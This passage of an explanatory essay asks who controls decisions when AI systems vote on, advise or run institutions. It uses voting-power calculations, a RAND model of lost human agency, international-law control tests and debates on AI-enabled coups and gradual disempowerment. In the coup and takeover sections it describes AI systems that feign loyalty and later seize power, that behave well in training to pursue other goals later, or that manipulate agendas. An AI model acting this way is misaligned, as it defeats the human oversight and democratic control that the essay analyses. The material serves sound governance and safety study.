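In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) argues that humans and machines can collaborate without being equals. He compares a self-driving car to a small child whose parent has told it to rake leaves. The child does most of the work, but the raking was the parent's idea, and the parent watches and steps in if it goes wrong. A self-driving car likewise pursues a goal and follows rules, but it doesn't choose the destination, and somebody can stop it or change its software. Nyholm concludes that the humans lead the collaboration and should answer for it, just as an adult who robs a bank with a child holding the gun should answer for the robbery.

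An AI system may have several human leaders. When someone buys a self-driving car that its maker monitors and updates, the owner chooses where to go and the maker largely decides how the car drives. To decide who is most responsible, Nyholm suggests asking who supervises the car, who can stop it, whose preferences it follows, who can best observe it and who understands how it works. Most of these questions resemble the tests of control in earlier sections, so calling the car a collaborator doesn't settle who controls it.

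Nyholm's account explicitly excludes machines that nobody can stop or update. Other cases are in between and doubtful. For example, a minister who has time to check only one draft in ten is like a parent who has gone indoors and occasionally looks out of the window. And if the system only ever carries out the minister's wishes, it is hard to see what calling this "collaboration" adds to saying that the minister uses the system.

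Others describe AI systems as team members. The 2025 review *Unraveling Human-AI Teaming* calls them "active collaborators" that make independent decisions. List thinks that a sufficiently autonomous AI system is an agent distinct from the people who built it, as adults are distinct from their parents. Fourie classifies a group as human only if all its members are human, so the minister's committee would be a non-human agent, in the same class as a corporation.

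People may use the group to avoid responsibility. If the library turns out to be derelict, the minister can say that the committee funded it, and the civil servant can point out that they opposed it. This problem already arises in groups of humans. In 1987, the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the courts did not seem to hold anyone adequately responsible. *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, by Storrs-Fox, starts from another British case, in which the National Health Service gave thousands of patients contaminated blood products despite a known risk.

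People can also try to avoid blame by claiming that someone else was in control. After a fatal crash in 2016, Tesla emphasised that the customer is "always in control and responsible", although the car had been steering itself and its sensors had failed to detect a truck. Nyholm notes that Tesla nevertheless promised to improve the sensors.

List replies that a group's responsibility adds to its members' responsibility rather than replacing it. Members can be responsible for what a group does if they knowingly carried it out, authorised it or designed the organisation. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, argues that without group responsibility some harms would leave a gap in responsibility, because the members' shares don't add up to enough. On this view, the minister may have to answer for the library because she or he signed the letter, agreed to buy the system and chose the committee's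 voting rule.

It is less clear that an AI system could be responsible for anything. Hakli and Mäkelä (2019) argue in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* that even a robot with every ability a moral agent needs would lack the autonomy required for responsibility, because of how it came to exist. If they are right, blaming the committee partly means blaming an AI system that can't be responsible. The system might still have a lot of control over the committee's decisions.

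### A vote with an AI member

If control comes in shares, a vote seems the easiest way to measure them. Suppose a grants board has three human members with one vote each and an AI system with two, and a grant needs three of the five votes to pass. The AI system has 40% of the votes, so it seems to have 40% of the control.

The American lawyer John Banzhaf showed in the 1960s that vote counts can be a misleading measure of power. In 1964, the six representatives on the governing board of Nassau County, New York, had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes, and passing anything took 58. Any two of the three representatives with the most votes could reach 58, but one of them together with all three smaller members had at most 56. The representative with 21 votes could therefore never change the result.

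The Banzhaf index counts how often each member could change the result. To calculate it, we list every group of members that could approve a grant by voting yes, then note each member whose switch to no would defeat it. The grants board has eight such groups.

| Who votes yes | Number of such groups | Votes for the grant | Whose switch would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three humans, without the AI system | 1 | 3 | Any of the humans |
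| The AI system and one human | 3 | 3 | Either of them |
| The AI system and two humans | 3 | 4 | Only the AI system |
| Everyone | 1 | 5 | Nobody |

The AI system could defeat the grant by switching its vote in 3 + 3 = 6 groups. Each human could do so in two groups, the one with all three humans and the one with only that human and the AI system. That makes 6 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 12 decisive switches in total, so the AI system has 6/12, or 50%, of the voting power and each human has 2/12, or about 17%.

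The index assumes that members vote independently and are equally likely to vote yes or no, so every combination of votes is equally likely. It also ignores abstentions, who wrote the proposal and how much money is at stake. On those assumptions, it is a kind of intervention test. Switching the AI system's vote changes the result in six of the eight combinations of human votes, or 75%, while switching one human's vote changes it 25% of the time. The figures for the AI system and the three humans add up to 150%, and the index scales them down to total 100%, so the AI system's "share" of 50% doesn't mean that it decides half of the grants.

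The assumption of independence matters a great deal in practice. The AI system's vote decides the result exactly when the humans disagree. If they disagree about only 10% of applications, the system decides only that 10%, even though its index is still 50%.

The humans could even deprive the AI system of all its power by taking a private vote first and then all three voting with the majority. Their three votes are enough to win, so the system's votes never matter. But a human who lost the private vote could break the agreement and side with the AI system, which would give the two of them three votes. The humans can keep control only if they all stick to the agreement even when breaking it would suit them, which is the kind of commitment Gilbert describes.

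Copies of the same AI system create the opposite problem. If two of the five members are AI systems and every member has one vote, each member has 20% of the power on paper, and the AI systems have 40% between them. If both systems run on the same model and always vote the same way, they act as one member with two votes, and their joint power is 50%.

### RAND's model of lost agency

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) applies similar ideas to whole societies. The report, written for RAND, an American research institute, uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups decide. Its central concept is a decisive coalition, a set of decision-makers whose agreement is enough to determine the outcome. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would stop it from being decisive.

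The three proposed metrics are how the decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. On the grants board, the eight groups in the table are the decisive coalitions. The AI system belongs to seven of them and each human to five. Four of the eight are minimal: the three humans together, and the AI system with any one human. The AI system is in three of these four, and those three have two members each.

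Before the AI system joined, any two of the three humans could have approved a grant by majority vote. Now all three must agree to approve one without the AI system, while the AI system needs only one of them. The smallest coalition that can approve a grant still has two members, so its size doesn't show that one of them must now be the AI system.

Moon and Boudreaux identify three ways humans can lose agency, by which they mean the capacity to shape collective outcomes. One is "AI enfranchisement", in which AI systems join the groups that make decisions. The next table shows what happens if the board keeps giving its AI system more votes and always requires a majority.

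| AI system's votes | Votes needed | AI system's share of votes | AI system's voting power | Minimal coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 3 | 0% | 0% | Any two humans |
| 1 | 3 of 4 | 25% | 25% | Any three members |
| 2 | 3 of 5 | 40% | 50% | AI system and one human, or all three humans |
| 3 | 4 of 6 | 50% | 70% | AI system and one human |
| 4 | 4 of 7 | 57% | 100% | AI system alone |

Another is disenfranchisement, in which humans stop taking part in the decision. Suppose one of the three humans retires and isn't replaced, and a grant still needs three votes. The AI system still has two votes, but its voting power rises from 50% to 60% because the remaining humans can no longer approve a grant without it.

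The third is agenda control, in which the AI system influences which options reach the humans, even if it has no vote. Suppose three humans decide by majority and the AI system shows them two of three projects. One human ranks the projects library, club, theatre; another ranks them club, theatre, library; and the last ranks them theatre, library, club. The library then beats the club, the club beats the theatre and the theatre beats the library, each by two votes to one. The system can get any of the three projects funded by choosing which one to leave out. All the decisive coalitions still consist entirely of humans, so counting votes would not reveal the system's influence.

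In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview about the model, Benjamin Boudreaux calls agenda control the subtlest of the three, because people wouldn't know about the options they never saw. An earlier section showed how much a proposer can gain from someone who can only say yes or no, and here the proposer can also divide the humans against each other.

In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. If that coalition has one member, *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (2016) and other work in social choice theory call that member a dictator. The AI system with four votes is an example. According to Boudreaux, such a state would be hard to reverse because the AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI systems from so many institutions would be slow and expensive.

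To identify this danger, we need to know who is in the minimal coalition and what happens when its members disagree, as well as how many minimal coalitions there are. A board with one human dictator would also have a single minimal coalition. So would a board that needed all four members to agree, but there every human could block every grant.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider requiring a minimum number of humans in decisive coalitions for high-stakes decisions. A minimum of one would change nothing on the grants board, because every decisive coalition already includes a human. With a minimum of two, the AI system and one human could no longer approve a grant by themselves. Approval would take three members, and any three would be enough. The AI system would keep its two votes, but its power would fall from 50% to 25%.

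### Persuasion between members

The three metrics record who belongs to which coalition but not why the members vote as they do. Suppose the AI system has no vote and only advises the three humans, who decide by majority. Each human follows its advice 90% of the time, independently of the others and whether the advice is for or against a grant. The chance of approval is then 2.8% if the system advises against the grant and 97.2% if it advises in favour, a difference of 94 percentage points. On the original board, where the system has two votes but persuades nobody, changing its vote from no to yes raises the chance by only 75 points.

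So an AI adviser with no votes can have more effect than an AI member with 40% of them. With the adviser, RAND's metrics would show an all-human board, and the Banzhaf index would give the AI system no power. Requiring two humans in every decisive coalition wouldn't limit the adviser's influence either.

RAND's recommendations mention testing when AI systems influence outcomes. In his own work, Boudreaux writes down his ideas before he asks an AI model anything, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him. The board could check its members the same way the ministry could check its reviewers, by having them decide some applications before they see the advice.

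## Does the question always have an answer?

When people can't agree on whether a minister or an AI system controls the grants, any of four things may be true:

- The answer is unknown. Suppose the minister has approved 1,000 drafts unchanged, and the ministry has never tested what the system would do if the minister wanted something else. An experiment could find out.
- Control is a matter of degree. In one of the imaginary ministries described earlier, changing the minister's preferences moved 16 grants and changing the system's moved 64. Both had some control, and the system had more.
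- The answer depends on what is asked. The minister may control the size of the budget but not which villages get the money.
- There is no answer. Everyone knows the facts and agrees on which grants they mean, but the minister passes two tests of control, the system passes the other two, and nothing settles which tests count.

People need an experiment when evidence is missing and a clearer question when the wording is ambiguous. They have to settle for a convention only when the question has no answer. Suppose a supplier's software secretly favoured a friend's projects and the ministry hadn't looked for evidence of this. Treating control as a philosophical puzzle would then benefit the supplier.

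### Whose control, and of what?

Chin and colleagues consider the question "are humans in control?" ambiguous because control is always relative to a party and a level of goal. A party can lose control of a low-level goal and keep control of a higher one. One of their examples is the payments company Klarna, whose AI assistant did the work of 700 customer service staff and handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. Routine queries took under two minutes instead of eleven, but service became much worse in unusual cases, and Klarna promised to rehire staff. It had lost control of the quality of its service but could still decide who provided it.

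The answer can also differ between people in the same company. In May 2026, Starbucks Korea promoted a tumbler it called a "tank" on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that many Koreans thought mocked the country's democracy movement. An AI tool had allegedly produced the slogan as a rhyme for an existing one. Seven people reportedly took part in a four-stage approval process, some of them signing without opening the attachments. Someone reportedly added the slogan later without submitting it for approval. The chief executive lost their job but probably didn't control the slogan. The person who added it had more control over it than the people who signed.

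"Humans" is an even less definite party. Chin and colleagues point out that humanity has no central authority and no explicit goals, although it sometimes acts as if it had both. For example, scientists noticed that industrial chemicals were thinning the ozone layer, governments banned the chemicals, and the layer is gradually recovering. But if every ministry in the world relied on the same few models, each could control its own grants while nobody controlled the combined result. By late 2025, three companies already supplied an estimated 88% of the language models that businesses build into their own software.

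Many disputes about who is in control disappear once people specify the outcome, the period and the parties. The table specifies these for a ministry where the minister sets the budget but can have the system's criteria rewritten only when the contract comes up for renewal next year. The developers can retrain the system in a day.

| Outcome | Period | Parties compared | Who is in control? |
|---|---|---|---|
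| Total spending on grants | This year | Minister and AI system | Minister |
| Which villages get libraries | This week | Minister and AI system | AI system |
| Which villages get libraries | The next two years | Minister and AI system | Minister |
| Which villages get libraries | This week | Developers and AI system | Developers |

Someone who defends the minister by pointing to total spending doesn't contradict a critic who points to this week's libraries. But people can choose an outcome to win the argument. A supplier who has to show that humans are in control will naturally talk about the budget, while a rejected village cares about its own library. It would be fairer to let the people affected choose the outcome before anyone examines the evidence.

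### One agent or two?

When we compare two parties, we assume that we can tell where one ends and the other begins, and what each wants. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues argue that both depend on choices the observer makes, which together they call a reference frame. The observer has to decide where the system's boundary lies, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful, and which changes in its behaviour count as adapting.

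The physicist Niels Bohr gave an example of the boundary problem. A person can treat a stick as part of their body, when they use it to feel their way, or as an object in their surroundings. Similarly, an observer could treat a minister and the AI system she consults all day as separate agents, or as one agent, "the minister's office", in which case they can't compete for control.

Goals are hard to identify from behaviour because any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C behaves exactly like one whose goal is to keep the room at 20°C. A system that valued every outcome equally could take any action, so no record of a system's behaviour can rule out that it is indifferent to everything. Observers can also disagree about whether a system adapts. Software that always produces the same draft from the same file is adaptive if producing a different draft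 for a different file counts, but not if only a change in its rule counts.

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, make part of this idea precise. They define an agent as a physical system together with an interpretation, which matches each internal state with beliefs, expressed as probabilities, and assigns the system a goal. The interpretation is consistent if the beliefs change as Bayes' theorem requires when new evidence arrives, and if the system always takes the best action given its beliefs and goal.

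Suppose a simple drafting system proposes a library whenever a village's file mentions a waiting list. On one interpretation, the system wants to fund libraries in villages that need them. It assumes that half of all villages need one, and that 80% of those villages have a waiting list, compared with 20% of the rest. When it reads about a waiting list, it becomes 80% sure that the village needs a library, so its best action is to propose one. On another interpretation, it wants the minister's signature, and the 80% is its confidence that the minister will sign. Both interpretations are consistent, with the same numbers and the same drafts. We could even say that the system wants to fund useless libraries and believes that waiting lists are a sign of uselessness, because Biehl and Virgo require only that beliefs be consistent, not that they be correct.

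The system's workings still rule out some interpretations. A second independent report of a waiting list should raise the probability from 80% to 94%. If the system is in the same internal state after one report as after two, that state can't stand for both probabilities, so the system isn't treating the reports as independent evidence. Biehl and Virgo's definition covers only systems that update their beliefs exactly, which real drafting software presumably doesn't do.

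The usual reply to frame-dependence is that some frames predict better than others. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed treating something as an agent when doing so helps predict its behavior. Supposing that a rolling rock wants to reach the bottom of the hill, for example, doesn't help predict its motion. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive usefulness could become a rule for choosing frames, though they think it is unclear which such rules are defensible.

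The rule would often work in the ministry. Suppose the minister switches from robotics clubs to libraries. An observer who treats the minister and the system as one agent with the minister's goals expects 90 library grants. An observer who treats them as two agents with different goals, and knows how little time the minister has, expects about 26. If there are 26, the second observer had the better frame.

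The earlier test for flattery, which changes the minister's opinion, could also distinguish a system that aims to get signatures from one that aims to meet villages' needs. But no such test is possible on software that reads only waiting lists, and there may be no fact about which of the two goals that software has.

That would matter less for control than for agency, because replacing the system's criteria changes the same 64 grants whatever we call its goal. The question can also still have an answer if that answer depends on a frame. A train's speed depends on whether someone measures it from the platform or from another train, but people who use the same frame get the same speed. Abel and colleagues describe the choice of frame as arbitrary, but so far their argument is purely philosophical, without a formal definition of a frame or a proof.

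### When the tests disagree

Suppose people agree to ask whether the minister or the AI system controls this year's awards, and they know all the facts. The minister told the system to help isolated villages and can cancel its contract at any time, so the minister passes the goals test and the reversal test. The system writes the minister's briefings and gets its way in 80% of their conflicts, so it passes the information test and the preference test. Louis XIII and Richelieu were in a similar position.

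One solution is to rank the tests and let the most important one decide. If the reversal test ranks first, the minister is in control, even if the briefings never give the minister a reason to cancel the contract. But it is hard to justify ranking either the reversal test or the information test first, because the minister's right to cancel and the system's control of the briefings can each defeat the other. A minister who knows nothing can't make good use of a right to cancel, but a minister who does cancel the contract also ends the system's control of the briefings.

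Weighting the tests avoids an all-or-nothing ranking. Suppose the minister scores 70 out of 100 for goals, 90 for reversal, 10 for information and 20 for preferences. With equal weights, the minister averages 47.5, and the system is slightly ahead. If reversal counts double, the minister averages 56 and is ahead. The facts about the ministry give no reason to prefer either set of weights.

Averaging also lets a high score on one test make up for a low score on another. If the minister hears about only 10% of the bad drafts and can stop 90% of those, they will stop 9% of all bad drafts. The average of 10 and 90 is 50, which makes the minister look far more powerful. So it is better to work out what the powers achieve together for a particular outcome. This minister can't stop most bad awards, but can get rid of the system if the whole programme visibly fails.

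Once we know all this, there may be nothing left to find out about who is *really* in control. Similarly, Canada is bigger than India in area but smaller in population, and there is no further fact about which country is really bigger.

The main objection to accepting that the question sometimes has no answer is practical. The supplier could excuse itself by pointing to the minister's right to cancel, and the minister could do the same by pointing to the supplier's briefings. But a detailed description of their powers leaves them less room for excuses than a simple verdict on who was in control, because it shows what each of them could have done.

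### Why a scale doesn't remove vagueness

A single test can also leave borderline cases, because "reliably" has no fixed meaning in the definition of control. An engineer can require a machine to work 95% of the time, but it is hard to set such a figure for creating "policies that voters like".

Suppose a minister who can get 90 of the 100 grants they want is in control, and one who can get only 10 is not. Control must end somewhere between those numbers, but it would be strange if a minister who could get 57 grants had it and one who could get 56 did not.

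A scale from 0 to 100 can show that the minister with 57 grants has slightly more control than the one with 56, which seems to solve this problem, but someone still has to choose what the scale measures. In an earlier example, the minister won 20% of the conflicts but about 96% of the disputed money, so the score would be either 20 or about 96, depending on which was counted.

It can also be unclear who belongs to each party. Chin and colleagues note that the field of mathematics may or may not include retired mathematicians. Similarly, a ministry may or may not include the supplier's engineers who work in its building, and including them could make its score much higher.

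People also have to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to let the ministry go on using the system. They can't use a score of 57 to decide unless someone has set a threshold. Calling everything from 40 to 60 "borderline" doesn't help much, because it creates two unclear boundaries in place of one.

### How much control is enough?

Courts have had to set such thresholds to decide when a country is responsible for fighters who aren't formally part of its forces. The best known comes from the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which rules on disputes between countries. In the 1980s, the United States financed, trained and equipped the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and helped plan their operations. Nicaragua argued that the United States was responsible for the contras' violations of the laws of war.

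In *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that the United States would be responsible for the contra rebels' violations of international law only if it had "effective control" of the particular operations in which they took place. General control over the contras was not enough, even though they depended heavily on American help. The United States was responsible for the acts of other agents, whom it had paid and instructed to carry out specific tasks such as mining ports, and for its own breaches in supporting the contras.

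The tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia, the ICTY (1999), found this standard too strict for organised armed groups. It was hearing an appeal in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. Some of the charges applied only if the war in Bosnia was international, which depended on whether the Bosnian Serb forces were acting for Yugoslavia. The judges held that "overall control" was enough. This meant that a state had to help coordinate or plan a group's military activity, beyond paying for and equipping it, but didn't have to order any particular crime. The International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor v. Duško Tadić* records that the judges found Yugoslavia had overall control, and convicted Tadić on charges of which he had earlier been acquitted.

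The ICTY reasoned that members of an organised group obey its leaders, so a state that controls the group as a whole should answer for the group's acts, even those that go against the state's instructions. Otherwise, states could avoid responsibility by having others act for them. For individuals and unorganised groups, the judges still required specific instructions from the state or its public approval afterwards.

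In 2007, the ICJ ruled on whether Serbia, as Yugoslavia's successor, was responsible for genocide at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Muslim men in July 1995. The ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007) sets out different requirements for different questions:

| Question | What the answer "yes" required | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Were the killers in effect part of the Yugoslav state? | "Complete dependence" on it | No |
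| Did they act under its direction or control? | Instructions for the killings or effective control of the operations | No |
| Should Yugoslavia have tried to stop them? | Influence over them and awareness of a serious risk | Yes |

The judges therefore found that Serbia had not committed genocide but had violated its duty to try to prevent it. To find that violation, they needed to establish only that Yugoslavia had means to try to stop the killings and clearly didn't use them, not that it could have succeeded. They ordered no financial compensation for this failure because that required proof that an attempt would have succeeded, which nobody had provided.

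The two courts' findings about Yugoslavia are compatible, since a state can have overall control of an army without effective control of a particular operation. The Tadić case also concerned 1992, and the ICJ noted that Yugoslavia's ties to the Bosnian Serbs had weakened somewhat by 1995. But the courts disagree about the law. The ICTY thought that logic required the same test for deciding both whether a state is responsible for a group's acts and whether a war is international. Cassese (2007), in *The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited in Light of the ICJ Judgment*, reports that the ICJ rejected the looser overall control test because the ICTY had developed it to classify wars and because it would make states responsible for too much. The dispute continues, and Rowe (2025) argues that the ICJ should adopt overall control as its test in armed conflicts.

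A law on AI systems could also set different thresholds for different purposes. Suppose the drafting system unlawfully rejects a village because of its residents' religion. If the law required effective control, the ministry would be responsible only if someone there had directed that rejection or controlled how the system handled the case. If overall control were enough, the ministry would be responsible because it pays for the system and plans its work, even if its instructions forbade discrimination. If influence were enough, the ministry would be at fault for knowing of a serious risk and doing nothing.

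A legislature might sensibly require influence for a duty to test the software, overall control for compensating the village, and effective control for convicting the minister of a crime. The village could then win its case against the ministry without proving that the minister had enough control to deserve punishment.

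## Does it matter who was in control of a catastrophe?

Suppose a president and four allies seize a country with the help of AI systems. Robots clear protesters from the capital on the president's orders, and AI systems do the work of officials who resign. Three years later, the five follow AI advice on every decision, from the budget to what they tell the public. It isn't obvious whether to call this human rule or AI rule.

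In Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider such a coup possible even in established democracies. Dictators have always needed soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom might refuse to cooperate. Sufficiently advanced AI could replace them all, and later the leader's closest allies too. The leader could then do whatever they liked. But if the AI systems had only pretended to be loyal, they might take power from the leader after the coup.

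The intervention test would distinguish these outcomes. If the president ordered the prison camps to close, either they would close or the AI systems would find a way to keep them open. Until the president gives an order that the systems would resist, the two regimes might look identical. In an online discussion of the report, someone asked how to classify a coup after which the AI systems are almost certain to end up in charge. The systems would keep the leader for a while because it helps with international politics, and the leader would believe that they ruled the country.

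### Would a human ruler be better?

Who was in control of a catastrophe matters because whoever rules afterward could shape the future for a very long time. Davidson argues in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* that a human ruler could be worse than an AI, though most people would probably prefer the human.

Davidson starts from the claim that current AI models are nicer, more patient and more honest than most people. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and people still profit from bad behaviour that nobody notices. Developers try to reward only good behaviour, and can monitor a model much more closely than a society can monitor its citizens. An AI system also seems less likely to act out of sadism or revenge. It would probably make fewer disastrous mistakes, although a human ruler who took AI advice might avoid those too.

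But the AI systems and people who seize power are likely to have worse values than average, and this could reverse the ranking. Suppose we score everyone's values, with higher being better. Humans average 50 with a standard deviation of 10. AI systems average 60 with a standard deviation of 30, because we know much less about what values future systems will have. If the scores follow a bell curve and only humans and AI systems scoring below 30 would seize power, those humans average about 26 and those AI systems about 14.

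Davidson accepts this reasoning but doubts that bad goals are the main reason for seizing power, and thinks a lack of respect for the law and for other people's freedom probably matters more. If so, an AI takeover would show that developers had failed to make the system accept human control, but they might still have given it fairly good goals. A human who seizes power is likely to be unusually self-obsessed. Davidson therefore leans towards thinking that AI rule would be less bad than rule by such a person, but warns that developers may increasingly train models on automated tasks that reward results and not kindness. Such a model might use much of the future for things worthless to humans.

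Among other objections, readers of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the online forum LessWrong commented that a system with terrible goals would also behave well in training, because that would be the best way to get a chance to pursue them later. How much today's good behaviour counts in favour of AI rule therefore depends on how well training shapes a system's goals, which researchers disagree about.

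Another objection was that AI rule is much more likely to end in human extinction. Few capable people want everyone dead, and even a tyrant usually wants others to admire or fear them. A reader fairly replied that past tyrants spared people partly because they needed them, and a ruler with advanced AI would not, so people might not be safe. But if people survive, their situation may improve, so human rule could be preferable even if the human had worse values than the AI.

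### Blame and deterrence

If the president's AI systems turn out to be in charge, the president is still to blame for the coup. As with drunk driving, the blame rests on an earlier decision, here the president's decision to give the robots their orders. Calling the result "AI rule" would be accurate, but it shouldn't excuse the president.

It is much less clear whom to blame for a takeover that no human intended. The developers may be to blame for negligence, but some philosophers doubt that an AI system can be responsible for anything. Punishing an AI system might also achieve little. The threat of a shutdown might deter a system that had goals to protect, but only if it expected that people could still shut it down after it took power.

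Human plotters have more to fear than AI systems do. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that a human has a single body that others can harm, which gives the human a reason to cooperate with them. Another replied that powerful AI might protect a ruler from assassination and even ageing. Deterrence therefore has to work mainly before a coup, while courts and police can still arrest people.

Doubts about AI can also deter a coup. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a 2025 podcast interview, Davidson says a president who knew AI systems had goals of their own would be unwise to put them in charge of a robot army. Solving the technical problem of making AI do what people want would remove this reason for caution. Davidson agrees that the risk of a coup would increase if everyone knew researchers had solved it.

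### The same loss and many of the same safeguards

It may make little difference to citizens who can no longer vote the government out whether a person or an AI system controls it. They have lost the same power in either case, and a robot that breaks up a protest is just as hard to resist whether it follows the president's orders or its own plans.

Many safeguards protect against both dangers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI companies examine their models and training data for hidden loyalties, share information about what the models can do, and secure the models against tampering, even by senior executives. An auditor who finds a hidden goal in a model can block its release without knowing whether an executive put the goal there or it arose by accident.

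Other safeguards work mainly against either human coups or AI takeovers. The report recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup. Davidson thinks that 10% of a robot army might be enough if the other 90% did nothing in a crisis. Dividing command among ten generals would make it harder for any of them to seize power, but it would help much less against AI systems that all ran on the same model and shared a goal. Making the robots perfectly obedient would prevent them from taking over, but a president could then order them to carry out a coup.

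This raises the question of whether one danger is worth accepting to avoid the other. Davidson ranks AI-enabled coups second in importance, after AI takeover, but thinks extra work on coups is more valuable because fewer people are doing it. In the discussion of the report, someone objected that if human rule were only a tenth as bad as AI rule, a coup might be good news, because it could end the race to build more powerful AI.

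Suppose AI rule would be a loss of 100 and human rule a loss of 10, and there is a 20% chance that AI systems will take over if nobody stages a coup. The expected loss is then 20. A successful coup that removed the danger of AI takeover would reduce the loss to 10.

The reply was that an attempted coup would make it easier for AI systems to take power. The plotters would have to trust the systems to do the fighting and planning, and couldn't easily use people to keep them in check, because most people would oppose the coup. If this raised the chance of AI takeover to 30%, and the plotters ruled in the other 70% of cases, the expected loss would be 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 10 = 37. The coup would reduce the expected loss below 20 only if it cut the chance of AI takeover from 20% to less than about 11%.

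The reply added that if the AI systems handed power to the plotters, this would suggest the systems were fairly trustworthy, so an AI takeover had probably been unlikely anyway. Someone else thought this was weak evidence, because the systems might still find the human leader useful. Either way, the case for welcoming a coup looks poor, even for someone who would much prefer a human ruler.

### Power that nobody takes

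Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe with no coup and perhaps no new ruler. They argue that governments and economies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because governments and economies need human labour. If AI systems do the work, the second reason disappears. For example, a government funded by taxes from AI companies has less reason to please its citizens. Companies can then use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more people.

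Humans can lose control without any AI system disobeying anyone. Suppose the owners of two competing companies tell their AI systems to make the company as powerful as possible, but only one company's owners add the condition that humans must stay in charge. If that condition slows their company down, the other company wins. The winning company's owners have got what they asked for, but they are no longer in charge of the company, and it would be hard to say who took control from them.

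In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen responded to the paper by asking, "When were humans ever in control to begin with?" He expected AI systems to keep one another in check instead of colluding against people. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that competition is enough to push people out, even without collusion. He added that checks among AI systems wouldn't protect people, just as checks and balances among humans don't protect monkeys. No single group of humans ever controlled the world, but people could replace institutions that failed them badly, because those institutions needed their cooperation.

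In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson instead doubts that the people who run governments and AI companies would lose power if their AI systems did what those people wanted. He finds accounts of gradual disempowerment convincing only if they involve AI systems with the wrong goals or end with a few humans holding most of the power. He also warns that it could be a grave mistake to refuse to hand decisions to AI systems that are wiser and less selfish than the people now making them.

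Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the gradual scenarios leave out conflict. They contain many processes that speed up the loss of power and none that slow it down, as if people would watch it happen without resisting. Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland's view that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper describing the gradual scenarios, compared humanity's prospects with those of kings who once owned everything and ended up as figureheads. But the history of kings also supports Jedlička, because Charles I of England and Louis XVI of France both lost their power in open conflict and knew they were losing it.

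These objections are good reasons to think that gradual disempowerment isn't inevitable, but they are less reassuring about what happens if it goes far. Davidson argues that people can deal with a gradual problem as it develops, when they will understand it better and have AI to help, whereas a coup may leave them no time. His argument requires that people still have the power to act once they understand the problem, and Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose that power.

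### Can people still correct the course?

For gradual disempowerment, it seems more useful to ask whether people can still correct the course than to ask who is in control. The question of who is in control may have no answer, and people could argue about it until it was too late to act.

Sienicki and Sienicki count people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and will never have a realistic way to regain it. By this standard, a country run entirely by AI systems that voters could remove next year is in less danger than one run entirely by a president whom nobody could remove.

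Military coups have sometimes failed because the officers couldn't run the country without other people's cooperation. Davidson told AXRP about one in Ghana, where discontent became so widespread that the officers eventually handed power back to a more democratic government. If AI systems could have replaced the people they depended on, the officers might have stayed in power. A country could therefore check whether it can still correct its course by asking what would stop working if its citizens went on strike.

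In a comment on the LessWrong version of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a reader suggested that "corrigibility", meaning roughly that an AI system accepts correction from humans, would solve the problem. It would help, because the owners of each system could still change its goals. But if any company that stopped to correct its systems lost out to its rivals, society as a whole might be unable to change direction even if every system were corrigible.

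Asking whether humans can correct the course doesn't replace asking who is in control. If only the president can redirect the AI systems, then a human can correct the course, but that gives everyone else little reassurance. We still have to ask which people can do it. The ability to correct a course also doesn't show that the course is good, or who was to blame for it.

The right test therefore depends on the purpose, much as courts require different degrees of control for different legal questions. The table applies this to the president's coup, on the assumption that the AI systems only pretended to be loyal.

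| Purpose | What to find out | Test | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging what the future will be like | Whose goals would win if the president and the AI systems disagreed? | Preference test, with interventions | The AI systems' |
| Assigning blame | Who chose to seize power, and understood enough to answer for it? | Goals test and tracing condition, at the time of the coup | The president and the four allies |
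| Choosing safeguards | Who could have noticed the plot, and who could have stopped it? | Information and reversal tests, before the coup | Auditors, developers, legislators and military officers |
| Recovering | Who could still remove the regime or change its course? | Reversal test, now | Anyone whose cooperation the AI systems still need |

A test applied at the wrong time can give the wrong answer. The president had control when ordering the coup but may have none three years later, so a court that looked only at the later period might blame nobody. Recovery is the most urgent of the four because, as Mowshowitz points out, the point of no return may come well before the worst harm.

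Anyone trying to restore democracy would also need to know who was really in charge. If the AI systems would obey an order to hold elections, putting pressure on the president makes sense. If they wouldn't, the president's agreement would achieve very little, and it would be better to find out which power stations and chip factories the systems still need people to run.
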